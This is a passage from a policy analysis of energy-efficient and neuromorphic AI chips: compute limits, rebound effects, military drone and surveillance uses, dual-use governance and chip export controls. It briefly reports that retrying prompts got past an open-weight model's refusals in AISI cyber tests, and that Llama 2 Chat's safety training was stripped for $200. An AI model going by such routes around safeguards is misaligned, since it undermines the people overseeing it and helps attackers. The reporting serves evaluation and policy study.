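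Ostrovsky thinks the companies will find ways around limits on power. A firm that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power, and the developer xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Recent construction supports this view, since the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For an American laboratory, then, limited power mostly causes delay. A more efficient chip is valuable because it lets the company do more computation with its existing power connection instead of waiting years for another.

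Financing may become a constraint later. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, after a case study of Anthropic, it still considered financing unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

A Chinese laboratory has more trouble getting chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where Huawei's own chips provide the computing power of about 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts. That is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1,200 for an H100, including its share of server and network power. Huawei uses about 70% more power for the same computation, which makes sense for a company that can get electricity more easily than better chips.

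Huawei's output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the main constraint until about 2028, when the lower performance of each chip starts to matter more. A Huawei chip that used half the power but the same amount of memory would do little to relieve the shortage, while a design that needed less memory could help much more, even if it saved no energy. NorthPole uses no high-bandwidth memory, though it can only run models that have already been trained.

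Poor software also reduces how much computation Chinese developers get from domestic chips. Epoch AI describes this software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Poor software lowers utilisation in the formula, so it can cancel a gain in operations per joule.

Ten megawatts is not much for a small state, about the demand of 8,000 to 10,000 homes based on CSIS's comparison for a larger supercomputer. With servers and networking, the example needs about 17 megawatts of equipment, and using it for 90 days would cost roughly $40 million according to Epoch AI's cost models. That excludes the research before the final run. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computing spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. At that share, the full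 cost would be at least $160 million. A government could pay this, but even with lower power consumption it would still need a seller willing and allowed to supply 14,300 chips, and engineers who know how to use them.

A criminal group would find it hard to buy or hide thousands of chips, and it doesn't need to train a model if it can download one. Electricity hardly matters for inference on this scale. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. Someone running a model at home would use more because they can't spread the energy over many users, but even at a hundred times as much, the electricity for each answer would cost about half a cent at American industrial prices. The group is limited instead by the quality of the best open-weight model and the price of a machine with enough memory to run it. A more efficient chip would help the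 group if it were also cheap or made the model portable.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper computation helps small developers reach what large ones have already done, but it helps the large ones as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process in two steps:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

A developer spends i dollars on training. The hardware function f_h gives b, the number of operations the money buys. The algorithm function f_a gives p, the performance of a model trained with b operations. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a, so either one raises performance for a given budget.

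Energy efficiency matters in this model only through the price of hardware and electricity, so by itself it adds little. In practice, chips have become cheaper per operation as well as more efficient, because denser circuits and lower-precision arithmetic improve both cost and efficiency.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of these improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. Suppose the combined gain from hardware and algorithms is threefold a year, and a new capability costs $100 million to train today. After a little over four years, a developer could reproduce it for $1 million. By then the original developer, still spending $100 million, could train a model with the equivalent of a hundred times as much computation and would probably have found new capabilities.

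Dangerous capabilities would usually appear first in the models of a few rich companies and spread later. The delay gives governments and developers time to detect a danger and prepare defences, perhaps using the more advanced models. Pilz and colleagues warn that a better model may not help defenders in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology.

Some specialised models never pass through this interval, because they need so little computation. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only 10^20 operations. One H100 at 40% utilisation could perform that many in three days. More efficient hardware can hardly widen access to a model that a single chip can already train in days.

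The leaders also lose their advantage when a task has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost no accuracy and everyone else can catch up. More often, a model may keep improving on tests after it is good enough for its practical purpose. It therefore matters whether a harmful task has such a ceiling. If a modest model can do the damage, it won't help much that leading companies have a better one.

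Pilz and colleagues' basic model holds each developer's budget constant, but the leaders' budgets have grown. They cite training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Large companies can also keep their best training methods secret, and some design their own chips. But a small group can skip training by downloading open weights, and a foreign government might steal closed ones.

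### Prices, algorithms and open models since 2025

Recent prices fit both halves of Pilz and colleagues' argument. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. They found that the price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. But the average price paid per token stayed roughly the same, because customers switched to better models as they came out.

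The data cover the price of using models rather than the cost of training them, which is what the theory is about. Prices also include profits, and Demirer and colleagues compare quality by benchmark scores, which may overstate the quality of a small model that does well on tests and less well elsewhere. Even so, a thousandfold fall in price is too large for these problems to fully explain.

Hardware can account for only a small part of the fall in price. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for AI chips, or grows about 2.7 times in three years. Pilz and colleagues mention a further gain of up to ten times from lower-precision arithmetic. Even if all of that gain came in the same three years, smaller and better-trained models, better software for serving them, and competition between sellers would still have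 to account for a factor of nearly 40.

Estimates of training efficiency also show algorithms improving faster than chips:

| Trend | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, AI chips in general | 1.26 |
| Energy efficiency, leading AI chips | 1.4 |
| Operations per dollar, AI chips | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2025 estimates | 3 to 10 |

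The figure for image recognition comes from a study that Pilz and colleagues cite, which found that the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. The 2025 estimates are less reliable. Aigazine, a news site, reports that one group estimates a gain of 3 to 8 times a year and another researcher about 10. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Aigazine credits some of the gain to hardware. But even the lowest is more than twice the yearly gain from chips. A developer who could never buy a better chip could still train a given model more cheaply each year, provided the new methods became public.

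DeepSeek, a Chinese company, demonstrated this in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced o1, the first model of this type, four months earlier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for comparable performance and published details of its training method. The report attributes much of the saving to algorithms, since American export controls had restricted the company's access to chips.

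The release of R1 shows that open models can lag behind closed ones by much less than the access effect would suggest, though one release can't establish the usual lag. At a combined gain of threefold a year, four months of progress would cut the cost of training by only about 30%. People who downloaded R1 paid nothing for training, because DeepSeek had already covered the cost.

Open models have not displaced the leaders commercially. They cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured quality, but Demirer and colleagues found that they consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and their share had declined since August 2025. Many customers evidently value something that benchmarks don't measure. The low share offers little reassurance about security, because someone who wants to avoid a company's safeguards will accept a worse model if it can do the job.

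The same data suggest that practical ceilings are common. Programmers mostly use models close to the best available, while customers who want translation or role-play choose much weaker ones. For those two uses, Pilz and colleagues' model predicts that the leaders' advantage will shrink as computation gets cheaper.

### The rebound effect

Cheaper computation also leads people to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. When the effect is so strong that efficiency increases the total use of a resource, it is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

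The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If ε is the elasticity of demand, a small fall of 1% in the price raises use by ε%. Suppose that the price of computation falls in proportion to the energy per operation. Then, writing η for operations per joule:

total energy ∝ η^(ε − 1)

If the price elasticity of demand for computation is above 1, a more efficient chip increases total energy use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1, total energy use falls but people still do more computation. At 0.5, for example, halving the price raises the amount of computation by 41%. The amount of computation people can do is what matters for security policy, so efficiency can be relevant even when total energy use falls.

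The assumption about price is wrong for energy savings alone, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Doubling operations per joule lowers the total cost by about 3.5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.1, demand would rise by only 4%, and energy use would fall by almost half. The rebound is much larger when a data centre is short of power, because the operator then fills its power connection with efficient chips, doubles its output and uses as much electricity as before. Cheaper chips and better algorithms also produce a strong rebound, because they reduce the main costs.

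Demirer and colleagues measured the elasticity from daily changes in what different providers charged for the same model. They interpret their estimates as evidence against the Jevons paradox, even though values just above 1 seem to support it weakly. Some customers who respond to a price cut have only switched from another provider, so demand across the whole market must respond less. The researchers also couldn't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

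Daily price changes reveal little about the long run, when developers can build new products around cheap tokens. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes this response in a theoretical model of the rebound, where lower prices attract more business and also lead developers to design systems that use more computation for each task. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about reasoning models, which can improve an answer by working on it for longer. It argues that as long as extra computation helps, there is no natural limit to how much users will want. Customers satisfied with weak models for translation are a counterexample, but hard problems in programming or research may well have no such limit.

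The history of data centres shows that a rebound in demand doesn't always cancel out energy savings. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that before the AI boom, data-centre workloads grew by 340% while energy use grew by only 20 to 70%, so the energy used per unit of work fell by more than 60%. In the United States, total consumption stayed near 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016. It then rose to 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023 as operators installed GPUs for AI, according to Berkeley Lab figures in ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom*.

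Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, explains part of the change. Earlier energy savings came largely from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into large cloud data centres. AI developers started in these more efficient data centres, so they can't make the same saving.

AI models also became far more useful in those years, so rising consumption doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. The best direct evidence is a 2022 study, cited in *Expert Assessment* (2025), in which Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged its staff to develop new uses.

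Developers of the largest models have used efficiency gains in much the same way. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train these models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. More efficient chips contributed a factor of up to 1.4, and longer training runs a factor of 1.26 to 1.5, but the power needed for a run still grew by a factor of 2.2 a year. Data centres show the same pattern. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its power capacity every ten. These rates imply that computation per watt improved by about 43% a year while the site's power capacity more than doubled.

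## Harmful and military uses that low-power AI makes easier

More efficient chips matter most for security when they let an army, a police force or a criminal do something new. They might let people run AI on small weapons that have no radio link, or keep cheap sensors on for months. They might also help people run capable models in private, or run many AI agents at once (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps). The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others, and each use depends on more than energy.

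### Drones without a radio link

An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or use the drone's transmissions to find it. A drone that interprets its sensor data and makes decisions on board avoids both problems. Penn State's *$12M grant to build animal-inspired sensing for autonomous drones and robots* (2026) describes a US Army-funded project with this aim. The engineers want to process radio and camera signals in analog form, using ideas from the human inner ear and the brains of locusts and owls. Drones could then work without a connection, or stay silent to hide their position. The engineers also plan to let drones in a swarm exchange messages that resemble background noise. These are still plans, with yearly demonstrations to follow.

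Researchers have already flown drones with brain-inspired chips. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-kilogram drone carrying Intel's first Loihi chip and an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. A neural network on the chip estimated the drone's motion from how the floor moved across the image, and the drone could hover, land and fly sideways without outside help. The chip ran the network about 200 times a second and used 27 microjoules per run, an average of about 5 milliwatts.

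Low-power processors add little to the flight time of a one-kilogram drone. Such a drone needs something like 100 watts just to hover, so a conventional processor drawing 10 watts would shorten its flight by only about a tenth. Efficiency matters much more for a 30-gram drone, which flies on a few watts and could neither lift nor power such a processor.

The 2023 drone also had very limited vision. Loihi could hold only a small network, so Paredes-Vallés and colleagues assumed a flat, motionless floor and used just the four corners of the image, each reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The drone could not see an obstacle in front of it, let alone recognise a vehicle.

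In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) gave a drone a harder task, flying around obstacles to a chosen point. It succeeded in seven of ten indoor trials and nine of ten outdoors. The navigation network on Loihi used about 12% of the power of a conventional version on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, a small GPU module for robots. However, the Loihi chip was not on the drone because it couldn't connect directly to the onboard computer. The drone sent its data by radio to another computer, which passed them to Loihi and radioed back the decision, so a jammer would have stopped the drone.

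The drone still carried a Jetson, which interpreted the camera data by simulating a spiking network. Jiang and colleagues report a fivefold power saving for this part too, but they probably estimated what suitable hardware would use. In simulated flights at the highest speed, the conventional version reached its target in 47 of 48 attempts and the spiking version in all 48. An army can therefore use ordinary chips to let drones navigate without a link, at least if the drones are large enough to carry them.

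### Military programmes for brain-inspired chips

The US Air Force has paid for brain-inspired hardware since 2014, when its research laboratory became the first paying customer for IBM's TrueNorth chip. According to MIT Technology Review's *Air Force Tests IBM's Brain-Inspired Chip as an Aerial Tank Spotter* (2017), the chip identified military and civilian vehicles in radar images about as accurately as a high-powered conventional computer, using less than a twentieth of the energy. Defense Daily's *Drone Likely First to Receive Neuromorphic Computing Under U.S. Air Force Effort* later described work towards possible use on a drone within five years.

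AFRL has also tried the technology in space. Its *Neuromorphic Computing for Space* describes an experiment on FalconSAT-X, a satellite launched in November 2023. Chips that draw about 100 milliwatts could let a small satellite analyse data continuously instead of saving power for part of each orbit.

A more recent contract concerns weapons directly. Defence Connect's *BrainChip engaged under US$1.8m contract with Air Force Research Laboratory* reports a 12-month project to adapt radar software to BrainChip's hardware. BrainChip's partner is the arms manufacturer Raytheon. The software analyses how an object's moving parts, such as a drone's rotors, alter its radar echo, which helps identify what the object is doing. I-Connect007 reports that the system, if it works, could go into missiles, drones and anti-drone defences.

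European governments are funding similar work. The Bulgarian newspaper article *Един малък BG чип пресъздава човешкия мозък* (24 Chasa) profiles Neuromorphica, a start-up that won €100,000 from NATO's DIANA technology programme in 2024. The company has since joined two projects that each receive about €5 million from the European Defence Fund. NAVISENSE-X is developing drone navigation that works without satellite positioning, and NEVMA uses event cameras that might spot fast drones and missiles.

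These reports document military interest, successful tests and an experiment in orbit, but none describes a weapon in service that depends on a brain-inspired chip. The Air Force's vehicle-recognition result, which came from a test on radar images, is the closest to a targeting capability. A working weapon also needs an airframe, an explosive and a network that can recognise its target in bad weather or when the target is camouflaged. An armed group would find it easier to buy a conventional processor, which comes with familiar software, than to obtain and program a research chip.

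### Continuous surveillance

A sensor in a remote place is useful only while its battery lasts. *Innatera's Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices* (Cox, 2026) describes a chip about 3 millimetres across that uses radar to tell people from pets and moving bushes. It can respond to movements as small as a heartbeat. In a doorbell, the chip keeps the camera and main processor off until it detects someone, which extends battery life from three months to 18. These figures come from the manufacturer, Innatera, which also claims that the chip uses 500 times less energy than conventional approaches. The doorbell's battery life increased only sixfold, presumably because its other parts still use power.

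Even a sixfold increase in battery life would matter to someone running a large sensor network. With 10,000 sensors, battery changes would fall from 40,000 a year to under 7,000. This could make it practical to watch a long border or a forest track, where there is no mains electricity. Longer battery life makes less difference in a city, where the police can plug their cameras in.

Detecting a person is also much easier than identifying one. An operator who wants to follow a particular person needs a sensor that captures enough detail, a database of faces or other identifying features, a network to report sightings, and staff to act on them. A chip that detects a heartbeat provides none of these, though it could turn on a camera that records faces.

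Companies already build facial recognition into military and security equipment, as a policy paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute discusses (SIPRI, 2025). The role of neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips is more speculative. *The Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Tara Mahfoud and three colleagues, predicted that brain research would lead to better neuromorphic computers, which would improve facial recognition in video and possibly the targeting of autonomous weapons. The essay gives no example of a neuromorphic system doing either. Conventional chips can also run facial recognition, so governments have not needed neuromorphic ones to use it.

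### Running open-weight models in private

A company that offers a closed model over the internet can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users. It loses these powers if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the model's safeguards and run copies on a private machine. The company can't recall those copies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how capable such models are at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and on simulated company networks where a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The closed models in this table are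 from Anthropic.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step attack | Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI concludes that the best open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate from the long attacks is less certain because AISI has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

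AISI warns against applying the lag of 4 to 7 months in cyberattacks to other capabilities, such as biology. The figure also can't be used to predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI has recorded. In a later joint assessment, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trails the leading American closed models.

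More efficient chips add little to this threat, because electricity is a minor cost for an attacker running a downloaded model. If DeepSeek isn't selling below cost, its own servers use less than $1.19 of electricity for a 100-million-token run.

Memory is a larger obstacle than power, since it takes several data-centre GPUs to run a trillion-parameter model quickly, and most individuals would have to rent them. Quantization and smaller models reduce the memory needed, and neither requires a more efficient chip. Low power matters more when someone wants to carry the machine around or hide it, since a large power draw can help others detect it.

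AISI's simulated attacks start with the attacker already inside the network, so a real attacker would also need to break in first. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intrusion and no penalty for setting off alarms. Attacking a well-defended company with the same model would therefore be harder.

### Many agents at once

With P watts of power, chips that produce e tokens per joule and agents that each need r tokens per second, the number of agents that can run at once is:

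N = P × e / r

A tenfold gain in efficiency allows ten times as many agents to run on the same power, if there is enough memory and computing capacity. IBM's 84-card NorthPole system would produce enough output for 190 agents at 50 tokens per second each, but its memory limits it to 28 users. A version that used half the power but had the same memory would still serve 28.

More agents also mean more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

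1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so they often fail in the same place. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If it lacked a skill needed for the next step, a thousand copies would probably stall there too. If it only lost track of a long plan, some copies might get further. AISI's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

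A thousand runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85,000 for Opus 4.5. A criminal group could afford any of these. Most of the difference comes from the models and what their sellers charge, since all three run on conventional chips. The group would still need to choose its targets, check the results and avoid the attention that a thousand simultaneous intrusions would attract. Efficient hardware would help a government or large company more if it already had enough chips and engineers but too little power.

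### Civilian benefits

Medical implants have perhaps the strongest need for low-power computing. An implant must not heat the tissue around it, and replacing its battery usually means surgery. In 2018, Mahfoud and colleagues described trials in which patients used signals from a brain implant to move an artificial limb. The implant records the activity of nerve cells in the areas that control movement, and software turns that activity into commands. A more efficient chip could do more of this processing inside the body. Mahfoud and colleagues also raised the theoretical possibility that a soldier with such an implant might one day control several robots at a distance.

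Local processing can also protect privacy. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to a provider. AISI lists this among the benefits of open models, along with the freedom to adapt them and the assurance that a provider can't change or withdraw them. Innatera's radar sensor can detect a person in a room without taking a picture. However, people may not notice a sensor that needs no camera, so the privacy benefit depends on who installed it and what it records.

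Energy-efficient chips use less electricity for a given task, although the rebound effect may cancel out the savings across a data centre. Some claims are exaggerated even for a single device. 24 Chasa's *Българска революция при дронове срещу пожари* reports Neuromorphica's claim that its chips could more than double the flight time of firefighting drones, which is now only 20 minutes with a load of water. Doubling it would require halving the whole drone's power use, and a drone carrying water uses nearly all its power to stay in the air. A better processor might still help it find its way through smoke.

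### The Human Brain Project and the dual-use label

The European Union had to deal with these overlapping uses in the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 to study the brain and build brain-inspired computers. The project received about €400 million in EU funding and involved more than 500 scientists and engineers. Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, explains that the funding rules required an "exclusive focus on civil applications". Military organisations could still take part, and researchers could develop general-purpose technology that armies might also use, as long as the research had a clear civil focus. For example, a chip designed for hospital robots could meet this condition even if an arms company later put it in a drone.

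The project's ethics team thought the rule was too narrow. In *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'* (December 2018), Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues proposed considering political, security, intelligence and military uses together. They defined research as "of concern" if it could threaten people's peace, health, safety, security or well-being, or if researchers carried it out "without responsible regard" to such uses. Under the second condition, a team could be at fault for ignoring how the police might use its work, even if no one had yet misused it.

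The team prepared the Opinion over several years, with help from experts and the public. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* describes a consultation of 2,289 people in 12 countries. The Opinion lists image analysis, threat detection and autonomous weapons among the technologies already in use or at an advanced stage. But the list combines brain-inspired systems with other AI and neuroscience, so it doesn't show that armies were using neuromorphic chips in these ways.

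Aicardi and colleagues recommended that the project assess possible uses of concern, make sure people used its data and services responsibly, and consider conditions for working with institutions that receive military funding. They asked the EU to look beyond researchers' intentions and to set up a body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. They also wanted neuroscientists' education to cover these issues.

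The project's leaders approved the Opinion and created a working group with members from every division. The project's ethics team later produced an online tool, presented in the Human Brain Project's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, to help researchers identify troubling uses. It is hard to tell how much difference these steps made. Ulnicane helped write the Opinion and co-chaired the working group, and her account doesn't mention any research that the group stopped or changed. *Experimentation, learning and dialogue*, another account from inside the project, acknowledges that legal compliance still tends to dominate efforts at responsible research. Research Professional News reports that the ethics team thought open science made it hard to manage how others applied the results.

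The main criticism of the dual-use label came from *The Limits of Dual Use*, whose four authors all worked on the Opinion too. They argue that dividing uses into civilian and military hides the question of which ones are harmful. Governments use soldiers for security at home, and police forces can use civilian technology to manipulate or spy on citizens. A rule about researchers' intentions can't prevent someone else from misusing their work later. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), an anthology from the project, repeats the argument and describes workshops where the ethics team and engineers wrote science-fiction scenarios about possible misuse.

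The criticism is right about early-stage research. Ulnicane notes that the EU borrowed its definition of dual-use from export law, which deals with goods, software and technology, so many scientists doing basic research conclude that it doesn't apply to them. But naming four areas of use doesn't settle which uses in each are harmful. An event camera that spots incoming missiles is military technology, and it may save lives on the ground. Customs officials also need a test they can apply to a product without predicting everything its buyers might do with it.

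SIPRI points to the same gap in export controls on AI software. Treaties give clear guidance on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but governments have not agreed which other military and security uses of AI are too dangerous to permit. SIPRI suggests that governments name specific uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, and add sensitive products, such as facial recognition systems, to their control lists. Naming specific uses and products would help an official more than either the dual-use label or the Opinion's four areas, though governments would have to agree on which to name.

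The dual-use label can attract money as well as suspicion. NATO's DIANA programme aims to speed up dual-use technology. The European Defence Fund pays for neuromorphic drone projects, while the EU's main research programme has required a civil focus. Ulnicane asks, but does not answer, how a laboratory with grants from both EU sources would keep its civil research separate from its defence work.

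## The security argument for controlling AI hardware

A government that can't police every harmful use of AI may try to control the chips instead. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The most capable AI needs a very large amount of compute.
2. The most dangerous uses need the most capable AI.
3. Governments can detect, count and withhold the chips that supply this compute.
4. Only a few firms can make those chips.
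5. The controls cost less than the harm they prevent.

Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the technical part of this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it has four properties. Large computing sites are detectable. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, meaning that anyone can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms. Sastry and colleagues don't endorse every control that relies on these properties, and warn that some could threaten privacy or give governments too much power.

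The official American argument focuses on China. In its October rule on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it wanted to keep China from using them for military modernisation and surveillance. It argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and make military decisions faster and more accurate. Its examples include target recognition, cyberattacks, unmanned combat systems and guidance for hypersonic weapons.

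### Compute and capability

Developers' spending is good evidence that capable AI needs a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, far faster than chips improved, so developers must have spent much more on it.

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Barnett concludes that governments should stop people from training dangerous models, because once such a model exists, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

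Energy-efficient chips save electricity but don't change how many operations a training run needs. Brain-inspired chips would weaken the premise if spiking networks could learn the same skills from much less computation, but the spiking language models built so far don't show this. Pan and colleagues, for example, used little computation to convert Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but they relied on the training Alibaba had already done. Sastry and colleagues also regard brain-inspired chips as useful mainly for inference. For now, these chips could help someone get around a control on inference, but they would hardly help with one on training.

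### Dangerous uses that need little compute

The link between danger and the most capable AI is strongest for cyberattacks. AISI found that newer and more capable models got further through a long simulated intrusion. The link is weaker for some of the military uses that BIS lists. Tests with IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi have shown that low-power chips can recognise military vehicles and fly a drone. A finished weapon can run a small model, although large models might help an army design it, which is part of what BIS claims.

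Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute can't reliably restrict small specialised models. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Keeping thousands of chips from a rival would not prevent work on this scale.

Brain-inspired chips fit the premise worst, because they help most in small drones and sensors, where a small model is often enough. To prevent harmful uses of such devices, officials would have to control chips that draw milliwatts and are also used in doorbells and wearables. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the controls, partly to protect privacy. That is sensible, but it means accepting that hardware controls won't prevent these harmful uses.

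### Detecting, counting and withholding chips

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because of its size, cooling equipment and power supply. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A determined government could build one underground, though the researchers know of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

More efficient hardware makes large computations easier to hide. A developer who wanted to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, would need about 32,000 H100-class chips at a site drawing roughly 55 megawatts in total. If the whole site became ten times as efficient, it would draw 5.5 megawatts, which is within the range of an ordinary factory. Inspectors would then learn much less from power records and depend more on records of chip sales. If each chip also became ten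 times as fast, the developer would need only 3,200 of them, which would be easier to smuggle.

Counting works well for GPUs and for NorthPole, but less well for spiking chips such as Loihi 2.

Whoever has a chip can easily withhold it. A cloud provider, for example, can cut off a customer, but an exporter loses this power once it sells the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips after the sale, notice when someone diverts them through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from renting chips or combining weaker ones. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. BIS has tried to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips by limiting performance density as well as speed.

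### Who can make the chips

Advanced chip manufacturing is concentrated in very few companies. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made on processes of 10 nanometres or less, and Samsung had the rest. Both depend on ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy these machines. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says this has kept SMIC at 7 nanometres, the process NVIDIA used for its A100 in 2020.

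Concentration makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it. McGuire also reports that TSMC, the company the controls most depend on, illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei's AI processors in 2023 and 2024.

The premise is much weaker for efficient chips made on older production lines. TSMC and Samsung had only about three-quarters of the contract market across all processes. NorthPole uses a 12-nanometre process, which is less demanding than the one SMIC already runs. It also needs no high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has controlled since December 2024. If a Chinese company could design a similar chip, the manufacturing controls probably wouldn't stop the company from making it.

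The company wouldn't need much factory capacity either. About 60 chips of NorthPole's size fit on a 12-inch silicon wafer, so the 3,700 needed to serve a trillion-parameter model would take about 62 wafers, or twice as many if half the chips failed. SMIC can process 1.12 million smaller, eight-inch wafers a month, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Only part of that capacity could make 12-nanometre chips, but even a small part would be enough.

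Such a machine could run a large model but not train one, and its designers would need their own software. Sastry and colleagues are right that neuromorphic chips will probably depend on the existing silicon industry for some time, but the older part of that industry is harder to control.

### How large the American lead is

Supporters argue that the controls have given the United States an enormous lead in computing power. McGuire compares Huawei with NVIDIA using a median and a high case for Huawei's output. The high case assumes twice as many chips, so the median share for 2026 is calculated as half the high one.

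| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's output, million chips | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's output, high case, million chips | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of NVIDIA's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Huawei's output, median case, million chips | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of NVIDIA's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |

In the high case, Huawei makes 40% as many chips as NVIDIA in 2027 but only 2% as much computing power, because McGuire expects NVIDIA's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late that year. The forecast assumes that NVIDIA increases production by 50% a year and releases a new chip each year, and that both companies' products match their published plans. It uses advertised speeds, which probably overstate Huawei's relative performance. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip performed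 60% as well as an H100. McGuire also leaves out other chipmakers. Including them would probably widen the gap, because Google alone makes about a third as much computing power as NVIDIA.

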